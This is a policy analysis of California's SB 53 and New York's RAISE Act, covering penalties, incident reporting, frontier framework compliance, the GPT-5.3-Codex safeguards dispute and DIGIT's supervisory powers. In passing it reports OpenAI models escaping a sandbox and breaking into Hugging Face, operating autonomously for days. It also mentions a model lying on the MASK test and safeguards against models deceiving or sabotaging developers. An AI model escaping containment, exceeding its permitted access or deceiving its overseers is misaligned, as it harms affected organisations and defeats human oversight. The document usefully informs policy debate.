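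### Penalties of up to $1 million per violation

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or submit a required document, or the document does not comply with the law
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- breaks its own framework
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement.

The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the September analysis for the California Assembly. The $1 million maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue.

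SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so the total penalty could vary widely until a court rules on the question. If the sample developer released three versions of its model after three days of testing each, the Attorney General might count one broken promise per version and ask for up to $3 million. The company could reply that it made a single decision to shorten its tests. The Attorney General could also count each of the 11 missing days separately, but that argument is weaker because the law does not mention daily penalties. A non-compliant transparency report would probably be a separate violation.

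The Attorney General has less to prove than the Commission in one respect. The Commission must show that a provider acted intentionally or negligently, but SB 53's penalty section contains no such requirement. A developer that broke its framework by accident would still be liable, although the penalty might be lower. The law has an explicit good-faith exception only for false statements.

The penalty section does not apply to frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less. The Attorney General would have to use another law to punish one of them for concealing an incident.

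Competitors, users and campaign groups cannot sue for SB 53 penalties, but they may be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They asked for court orders, not penalties. The law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which will probably be a major point of dispute.

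### Confidential reports and yearly statistics

The public cannot obtain the filings held by OES through a records request, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and employee reports from the California Public Records Act. Lawmakers said disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. According to CalMatters (2025), OES may also redact what companies consider trade secrets when it shares incident reports with legislators and the Governor.

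From 1 January 2027, OES must report every year to the Legislature and the Governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It must anonymise and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The first report may contain little information. So few companies develop frontier models that even a short description of an incident could identify the developer, which gives OES a reason to write in general terms. The Hugging Face breach will probably not appear as a critical safety incident, because the state considers it below the threshold. The law also does not require OES to report on the summaries of risk from internal use, so the public will not learn from the yearly report how many companies submitted them or whether they identified serious risks.

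As of early December 2026, there was no public count of the incident reports or summaries OES had received, so outsiders could not tell whether companies had reported no incidents or had reported some that OES was keeping confidential. OES could probably publish a total before the yearly report, because the exemption from public records requests covers the reports but not their number.

### What California gave up with SB 1047

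Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 contained several supervisory tools that SB 53 lacks. Besides the annual independent audit, it would have:

- prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- required developers to be able to shut a model down completely
- given the Attorney General access to a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request
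- required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours
- let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction.

Audits returned in a July 2025 draft of SB 53, which would have required a third party to check each year whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow, but the final law omits it. Winshell (2025) writes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the tech industry weakened the bill.

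Newsom objected to SB 1047 because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whatever their use. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed, because it also selects models by computing power.

Singer and colleagues offer a better defence of the narrow law. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in ineffective methods, but waiting to regulate could leave the public exposed. A disclosure law lets the state collect evidence before deciding what to require. It also doesn't require officials to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, which they may not be equipped to do.

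This is a reasonable argument against a release ban in 2025, and the shortage of auditors was a reason to delay audits. Neither explains why lawmakers left out a power to request records. Officials don't need a scientific consensus on AI risk to ask how many days a test lasted. A law intended to produce evidence also works better if someone can check that evidence.

Pho reported that, after the Hugging Face breach, Wiener argued that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. SB 1047 would probably have covered the breach better, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had yet occurred. The Attorney General might then have received a report within three days. SB 1047 would not necessarily have prevented the breach, since OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch.

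OpenAI has also changed its position. It had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August 2026 it said that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). By early December, Bonta and a state senator had introduced a bill to strengthen the state's safeguards and set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). Officials would still need access to companies' records to find out whether anyone was exceeding those limits.

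## Liability for false statements and broken framework promises

Under SB 53, a developer that promises its testers two weeks in its framework has to give them two weeks, even though the law doesn't set a length for safety tests. If the developer allows only three days, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty for the broken promise, and another for the false statement if the developer announces that it kept the promise. New York's Attorney General will be able to bring both kinds of case from 1 January 2027.

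### The duty to follow the framework

The California Legislature requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. "Implement" and "comply with" suggest different failures. For example, a company has not implemented its framework if it never hires the outside testers the framework describes, and has failed to comply if it normally uses them but skips a test because a rival is about to launch.

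The penalty clause applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", whatever its intent. A developer is therefore liable even if the shorter test turned out to be enough or a manager honestly misread the framework.

The duty applies only to the document that serves as the developer's framework under the law. A company can publish stricter promises elsewhere, and breaking one of those is not in itself a violation.

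The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the same duty. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for any harm. That argument would not help a developer that shortened its own test, because the Attorney General does not have to show that the broken promise harmed anyone.

### The ban on false and misleading statements

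Under both state laws, no frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks of its models or how it manages those risks. Large frontier developers also may not make such a statement about whether they have implemented or followed their framework.

The ban also covers statements made outside official filings. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its framework (Fortune, 2026). A court would probably treat such a post as a statement by the company. In the EU, by contrast, the fines for misleading information apply to answers to the Commission's requests.

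Large developers cannot avoid the ban by staying silent, because their transparency report for each new model has to include some statement about compliance.

A statement can also mislead without being false. If a framework promises two weeks of outside testing and the testers get three days, the developer can still truthfully say that "outside testers tried to break the model's safeguards." But someone who had read the framework would assume that the testers had two weeks.

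According to the National Law Review, the version New York's lawmakers first passed prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the act. The final text drops "knowingly" and covers statements made anywhere, but it no longer mentions omissions.

Both states exempt a statement that the developer made "in good faith" and that was also "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose the sample developer's press officer honestly believed that the testers had two weeks. If the press officer had relied on a signed test report that contained an error, the exemption would probably apply. If nobody had checked, the statement might be honest but unreasonable.

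Neither law specifies who has to prove good faith. A court might put the burden on the company, since the company would be relying on the exception and would hold most of the evidence.

### What the Attorney General would have to prove

The table applies both theories to the developer that promised two weeks of testing and allowed three days.

| | Broken promise | False or misleading statement |
|---|---|---|
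| The company's words | The framework in force at the time promised two weeks | The company announced that it had followed its framework |
| The facts | Testers had three days | Testers had three days, so the announcement was false |
| Materiality | No requirement | The false part has to matter |
| State of mind | No requirement | The exception applies if the company was honest and reasonable |
| Evidence from inside the company | Dated versions of the framework, the testers' contract, access logs | The same records, plus drafts of the announcement and messages showing what its authors knew |

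Neither law defines "materially". In consumer and securities cases, American courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would consider the information important. Cutting eleven days from a fourteen-day test would probably meet that standard, but ending the test an hour early would not. Ending it an hour early would still technically break the framework, though the penalty would presumably be small.

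When the wording is ambiguous, the Attorney General would also want earlier drafts, explanations that the company gave its staff, and records of how it had applied the same sentence to previous models. Some companies have promised to keep such records. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to documenting the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, the internal group of leaders that recommends safeguards. The Attorney General could subpoena those documents.

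### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public test of these rules came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's denial on 10 February.

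OpenAI was treating the model as "High" for cybersecurity, meaning it might be able to automate serious cyberattacks. The company had added safeguards against misuse by customers, such as automated monitoring and identity checks for some users. The dispute concerned safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

The disputed wording is in a table in the Preparedness Framework. Under the safeguards column, for a model at the High level, OpenAI must "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment (extensive use by the company itself), with no further condition. In the adjacent risk column, OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass its controls could undermine the company's management of all other risks "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".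 The framework defines this capability as carrying out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, says the company had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, but acknowledged that it did "not currently have robust evaluations" for it and relied on substitute tests.

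A company spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", and that internal experts had confirmed the test results. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, and should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous. Both groups had signed a letter supporting SB 53, published by Encode AI (2025).

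The California Attorney General's Office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, it had not announced a case over the allegation.

### Which reading is better?

OpenAI can argue that its framework matches safeguards to risks, so if a risk arises only when a model also has long-range autonomy, a model without that autonomy does not need the safeguard. The table even calls its entries "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", although a guideline that begins with "require" is hard to treat as optional.

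The critics can point to a second table, whose entry on long-range autonomy requires a "misalignment" safeguards report for a model that is High in any of the main risk categories. OpenAI could answer that this entry applies only to models with long-range autonomy, since otherwise its earlier models that were High for biology would also have needed such a report. The lack of those reports might show either that OpenAI never read the rule as the critics do or that it had been breaking the rule for some time.

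A third passage supports the critics' reading. The framework lists arguments OpenAI can use to show it is protected against a misaligned model, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". If OpenAI believes its model lacks autonomy, it can therefore make that case in a safeguards report, with evidence of how reliable the conclusion is. OpenAI instead treated the lack of autonomy as a reason it did not need the safeguards at all. The critics' reading is better overall, but OpenAI's is not absurd.

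The evidence on autonomy was also mixed. According to the system card, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep finding new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. But the security company Irregular found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

### How a case against OpenAI might go

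To prove a broken promise, the Attorney General would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally required framework in February. In the reply Nolan reported, OpenAI defended its reading of the document and did not deny that the document was binding. The Attorney General would then have to win the dispute over the wording and show that OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale.

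OpenAI's system card would be some of the proof that the safeguards fell short. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that its internal monitoring worked only after the fact and would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading would not be a defence.

A case over a false statement would be weaker. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings, points out that the system card's introduction describes OpenAI as "activating the associated safeguards". Someone who read only that sentence might think every required safeguard was in place. But OpenAI disclosed its reading of the framework and the limits of its monitoring later in the same document, which supports its claim to good faith.

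Internal messages could change that assessment. If staff had understood the rule as the critics do, and managers adopted the narrower reading only when they realised the safeguards would not be ready, OpenAI could hardly claim that it made its statements about compliance in good faith. The date when the company "recently realized" the ambiguity would therefore matter.

OpenAI presented the note in the system card as a clarification. If the note changed what the framework required, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified framework with a justification. Even a valid change on the day of release could not excuse a breach during earlier internal use.

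### When another document becomes the legal framework

The dispute resumed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The models had reportedly operated independently for days, which suggested long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

Critics also argued that the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston accepted that the wording left room for dispute, because one way to reach the level is to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the level, but promised a technical report. By late August,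 according to Fortune, OpenAI had announced that another model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold and that the company had paused some internal work on it.

By July, however, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, had replaced the Preparedness Framework as the document that mattered most under SB 53. The new framework states that it "is our Frontier AI Framework" under California's law.

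The new framework describes its top tier for cyberattacks in almost the same words as the old Critical level, but without the promise to halt development. It commits OpenAI to use "appropriate" safety mitigations and not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. It also drops the specific requirement for misalignment safeguards during large-scale internal use. An Attorney General would therefore have found it much harder to prove a broken promise in July than in February.

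OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that the law does not require. A reasonable argument for allowing this is that companies might make fewer voluntary promises if every one became legally binding.

OpenAI can move a promise from its legal framework to a voluntary document, but the ban on false statements still covers what it says about keeping that promise. If it falsely announced that it had halted a model's development as its voluntary Preparedness Framework required, that would be a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk.

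### The incentive to write vague frameworks

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has separate legal and voluntary documents. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It defines levels of risk but does not bind the company to particular safeguards at each level. Anthropic's more detailed promises were in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, it dropped that policy's central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. SB 53's requirement to publish and justify changes would not apply to a purely voluntary policy.

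The main objection to making companies follow their own frameworks is that a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less. The xAI case shows what can happen to a company that promises something measurable. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, but anyone could compare the two numbers. SB 53 was not yet in force, but now that it is, such a comparison could start a penalty case.

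Vague wording does not always protect a company. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google could hardly call that gap immaterial. According to Gallagher, Google answered that Deep Think still ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and that it had also conducted further ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model. The timing alone does not prove this, but if it is true, Google's explanation might itself be a false statement.

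A precise promise can also put pressure on the people who decide whether a model has triggered it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a regulator who checked only whether the required safeguards were in place would miss a company that had avoided them by underestimating its model's capabilities.

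### One promise in two versions

The sample developer could write its commitment to outside testing precisely:

> Before releasing a model that can give a layperson substantial help in making a biological weapon, we will give outside testers at least 14 days to try to break its safeguards. We will release it only if they fail.

It could also write:

> Before releasing such a model, we may seek input from outside experts on its safeguards, as appropriate.

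The vague version is realistic, since OpenAI writes in its new framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". The two versions would have very different consequences after three days of testing.

| | Precise version | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company break its framework? | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Can it announce "We followed our framework"? | No, that is false | Probably |
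| Can it announce "Testers had two weeks"? | No, that is false | No, that is false |
| What would settle the matter? | The dates when testers had access | Little, because the company never had to consult anyone |
| What if it decides on three days in advance? | It must publish the change and a justification within 30 days | It has nothing to change |

The last row shows another advantage of vagueness. A company with a vague framework can test for two weeks this year and three days the next without publishing anything about the change, whereas a company with a precise one has to tell the public when it lowers its standards. The ban on false statements would help only if the company made a specific claim about the test, which it can avoid by keeping its transparency report vague too.

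### Minimum content, published reasons and reputation

Supporters of the laws can answer that companies are not free to publish an empty framework. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company uses outside assessors, and publishing a document that does not comply is a violation. The Attorney General could argue that "we may seek input" does not describe how the company uses assessors. That argument would be stronger in New York, where the description has to be "in detail". But the content rules make it harder to omit a subject than to say something weak about it. A company could describe its selection process at length and still promise no minimum period of testing.

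Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has defended this flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that politicians should not write technical standards but does not want the companies to write them either. Gallagher points instead to accounting, where an independent expert body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. A similar body for AI could decide how long outside testing should last, so lawmakers would not have to put a number in the statute.

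The duty to publish reasons makes it riskier to weaken a precise promise. The company can explain itself after the change, but the explanation is also a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If the sample developer wrote that new research showed three days was enough, while its managers had discussed only a rival's launch in their messages, the Attorney General could bring a case over the false explanation. Admitting that it wanted to keep up with its rival would be embarrassing but legal.

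Embarrassment matters more to a company when its customers, employees and investors care and have a safer company to turn to. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. Public criticism had not prevented those changes. When the leading companies all retreat from similar promises, each has less reason to fear losing customers to a stricter competitor.

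## New York: a financial regulator as AI supervisor

New York created a dedicated office to supervise AI developers, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. California instead split this work between an emergency agency and the Attorney General. From 1 January 2027, DIGIT will register large frontier developers, receive their reports, charge them for its costs and write rules. DFS examiners can go into a bank and read its files, but the RAISE Act does not give DIGIT that power over an AI company.

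### How the law changed before taking effect

Many summaries of the RAISE Act still describe the June 2025 text, which an amendment on 27 March 2026 replaced before it took effect. Governor Hochul had objected that the earlier text would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

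The biggest loss for supervision was the independent audit. The June text required a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its safety protocol (the earlier name for a framework). The developer also had to publish a redacted audit report and send the report to the state's homeland security division, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The maximum penalties also fell by 90%. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

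| | Text passed in June 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Unredacted safety document | Available to the Attorney General and the homeland security division | The developer keeps it for five years but has no duty to hand it over |
| Release of a model that poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
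| Dedicated office | None | DIGIT, within DFS |
| Registration and fees | None | Required of large frontier developers |

In the sample case, an auditor would probably have compared the promised two weeks of testing with the dates when the testers had access to the model, but the final text doesn't assign that check to anyone outside the company.

### Registration and fees

Under the final text on the New York State Senate's website, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must list everyone who owns, or owned in the previous five years, 5% or more of it. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. Developers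 renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a model changes owner.

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Outsiders will then be able to see which companies accept that the law covers them, which they cannot do in California. The contact people are responsible for "receiving inquiries" from officials, but the statute sets no deadline for answering and no specific penalty for refusing to.

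DFS will divide DIGIT's costs among the large frontier developers in pro rata shares, but the statute does not define the basis for them. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold would pay as much as Google if DFS split the bill equally, but far less if DFS based the shares on revenue.

### Incident reports and risk summaries

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so delaying a formal determination does not extend the deadline.

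However, the shorter reporting deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and New York copied California's narrow definition of that term. If DIGIT interpreted the definition as California has, it would not have received a report on the Hugging Face breach either.

Large frontier developers must also send DIGIT summaries of risk from internal use, like those OES receives. Unlike OES, DIGIT must agree before a developer can depart from the three-month schedule.

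DIGIT may pass incident reports and risk summaries to other public bodies, and it must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. This addresses a weakness in California's law, under which the lawyers who can sue might never learn that a worrying summary exists. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests also sharing confidential reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Illinois, which has also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), could be one of those states.

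The public cannot obtain incident reports under the state's Freedom of Information Law. The exemption for risk summaries has a drafting error. It refers to summaries filed under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A journalist could use the error to argue for the release of a summary, but would probably fail because the lawmakers' intention is clear and DIGIT could also invoke the general exemption for trade secrets.

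DIGIT must report annually to the Governor and legislative leaders from 1 January 2028, a year later than in California. Each report will contain anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents DIGIT has reviewed, along with any changes to the law that it recommends.

### What DIGIT can penalise and what it must leave to the Attorney General

DIGIT can impose penalties only over registration and fees, after giving the company notice and a hearing. The Attorney General has to go to court to seek penalties for any other violation. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes DIGIT's role more broadly, as an office that will "enforce the law".

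| Violation by a large frontier developer | Who acts | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Operating without a disclosure statement, or leaving false information in one uncorrected | DIGIT | $1,000 a day |
| Not paying fees | DIGIT | The amount owed |
| Failing to publish or submit a compliant document | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Failing to report a critical safety incident | Attorney General | Same |
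| Breaking its own framework | Attorney General | Same |
| Making a prohibited false or misleading statement | Attorney General | Same |

DIGIT's daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in less than seven hours. That would be a weak deterrent by itself, but a missing disclosure statement probably also counts as a failure to submit a required document, so the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million as well.

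The maximum penalty rises after the first violation, so the most a developer could owe depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose the sample developer released three versions of its model after three days of testing each. If each release is a separate violation, the maximum is $1 million plus $3 million plus $3 million, or $7 million. In California, it would be $3 million. The developer could reply that a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already penalised an earlier one, and New York's statute does not settle whether that is correct.

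As in California, the Attorney General cannot use these penalties against smaller frontier developers. Private parties cannot sue under the RAISE Act.

The Act does not mention subpoenas or court orders to stop dangerous conduct, but it leaves existing remedies in place. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General subpoena records and ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently acting illegally. That standard might not cover a single shortened test, but it could cover a practice of shortening tests. New York's strongest investigative power over AI developers therefore belongs to the Attorney General, who doesn't supervise them day to day.

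### How DFS supervises a bank

A state-chartered bank needs permission from the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) to open, and DFS can take that permission away. DFS supervises the bank mainly through examinations. Examiners visit regularly, whether or not they suspect a problem. They read loan files and board minutes, question managers, and give the bank a confidential report on the problems it has to fix.

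The department's cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR 500, applies to banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and other companies with a DFS licence. They must assess their risks, maintain a cybersecurity programme and notify DFS of serious incidents within 72 hours. By 15 April each year, a company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign a statement either that the company materially complied with the rule during the previous year or that it did not. The company must keep the supporting records for five years and hand them over if DFS asks.

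DFS used several of these tools together against a mortgage lender, Residential Mortgage Services. During a 2020 examination, officials discovered that in 2019 an intruder had got into the email account of an employee who handled borrowers' personal data. The lender had not reported the breach or properly investigated it, but had certified that it was complying with the rule. In a March 2021 consent order (a binding settlement), it agreed to pay $1.5 million and improve its security.

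Without the examination, DFS might never have learned of the breach. The certification also made the lender's position worse, because senior people had signed an incorrect statement. A company that depends on a DFS licence also has good reason to settle.

### Which of these tools DIGIT has

| Tool | DFS and a bank or licensed lender | DIGIT and an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | DFS can refuse or revoke it | The developer registers, and DIGIT has no stated power to refuse or revoke the registration |
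| Examination | Regular, without any suspicion | None |
| Yearly certification | Signed by senior executives | None in the statute |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Consent orders | Can combine penalties with required improvements | Not mentioned; the Attorney General can settle cases |
| Fees | The industry pays | The industry pays |

A developer may not operate in New York without registering. DIGIT mainly checks whether the developer has filed a complete statement and paid, whereas a licensing authority would judge whether it is fit to do business. A developer that had repeatedly broken its safety framework could still register.

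On paper, New York will have more control over buy-now-pay-later lenders, which let shoppers pay in instalments, than over AI developers whose models might help somebody make a biological weapon. In July 2026, DFS proposed a rule for these lenders that covers licence applications, capital requirements, underwriting standards and limits on fees, according to Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute* (2026).

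The law firm Alston & Bird wrote that DFS now has "direct regulatory authority" over large AI developers outside the financial sector. That is true of registration, reporting and rulemaking, but DFS would find it much harder to argue that its power to examine financial companies extends to AI developers. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, while DFS's examination powers come from laws about banking, insurance and other financial services. Even within finance, DFS doesn't always rely on those powers. Its *Request for Information Regarding Buy Now Pay Later Activities* cited the department's "statutory examination authority, as applicable", but made answers voluntary.

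If DIGIT suspected that the sample developer had cut its test to three days, an official could call the company's contact person and ask about it, whereas a bank examiner with the same suspicion could ask to see the file. If the developer declined to answer, DIGIT would have to take its suspicion to the Attorney General.

### What DIGIT could add by rule

DIGIT could close part of the gap itself. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) authorises it to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". DIGIT may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as providing information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to the office. California's OES can make rules only to recognise federal incident reporting, which DIGIT can do as well.

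For the sample commitment to give outside testers two weeks of access to the model, the most useful rule DIGIT could make would require developers to state in each transparency report how many days testers had. A developer that gave them only three days would then have to either disclose that it broke its promise or make a false statement, over which the Attorney General could bring a case once the access records came to light.

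DIGIT could also require a yearly certification, as the cybersecurity rule does. An executive who has to sign a statement that the company followed its framework will probably ask whether it did. The signature would also make it harder for the company to blame a misinformed press officer later. A certification requirement fits fairly well within the power to require additional reports.

An audit requirement would be riskier. New York courts can strike down a rule if the agency made a policy choice that belongs to the Legislature, and the Legislature removed the audit requirement from the law. A developer could make a similar argument against a rule that set minimum safety standards, because the final text contains none. Even the reporting power is open to dispute, since lawmakers wrote that DIGIT "may consider" new requirements, not that it may impose them. The better reading is that DIGIT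 may do both, because a power to consider rules it could never adopt would be pointless.

By early December 2026, DIGIT had apparently not proposed any rules. State agencies normally have to allow 60 days for public comment, so a proposal made that month could not have become final before the law took effect. DFS took about 14 months to go from the buy-now-pay-later law to a formal proposal, with a request for information and a draft in between. At the same pace, DIGIT would propose its first rules around the end of May 2027. The buy-now-pay-later law does not take effect until DFS has adopted its regulations, but the RAISE Act takes effect on a fixed date, so developers will at first have only the statute to follow.

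### Why lawmakers might choose a financial regulator

The statute does not give a reason for choosing DFS, but there are good practical ones. DFS already receives incident reports within 72 hours, handles confidential information, writes technical rules and charges an industry for the cost of supervising it. It adopted its cybersecurity rule under its general powers over financial companies, without a specific cybersecurity law. OES, by contrast, is an emergency agency that does not usually supervise companies.

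DFS also has some experience with companies that use AI or could be harmed by it. It has told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new AI model can be a reason to update their cyber risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. If a developer reported a theft of model weights that had injured someone, DFS could warn the banks the thieves might target next.

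Another advantage of fee funding is that if more companies train frontier models and add to DIGIT's workload, they will also share its cost. The fees are compulsory, so a developer cannot withhold them to punish the office. But only a few companies will pay them, and each has an incentive to complain that the office is too big.

The main argument against DFS is that it has no record of supervising AI models. An examiner who can spot a bad loan may not know whether a test for biological-weapons knowledge brought out everything a model could do. This is a serious objection if DIGIT is supposed to judge whether frameworks are adequate, but the RAISE Act mostly requires developers to follow the frameworks they wrote. Finding out whether testers had two weeks or three days means reading dates, contracts and messages, which bank examiners are used to doing.

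DFS is therefore better suited to checking whether a developer kept its promises than to judging whether those promises were adequate. But its skill in checking comes largely from conducting examinations, and lawmakers did not give DIGIT the power to conduct them. They also gave DIGIT no licence to revoke, so it lacks much of the leverage that makes banks cooperate with DFS.

### Preparations and the proposed RAISE Act 2.0

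In September 2026, Hochul introduced DIGIT's deputy director, Marc Gilman, who will oversee the law's rollout (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January to register (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Cristy Phillips, who previously worked in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit.

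Also on 10 November, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. Its researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The centre is to test frontier models independently, drawing on institutions across the state, according to PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline* (2026). It could supply some of the technical knowledge that DFS lacks. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to give anyone access to their models, so the centre will have to test what is publicly available or rely on companies to grant access voluntarily.

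Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the original law, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill at the end of October. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would:

- require independent examiners, licensed by the state, to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments
- let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated AI research, when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks
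- let the Attorney General ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York
- require quarterly reports on how much of a developer's AI research is automated
- require developers to report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours.

The bill would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. This would include well-funded companies with no products on sale, which the current revenue threshold excludes.

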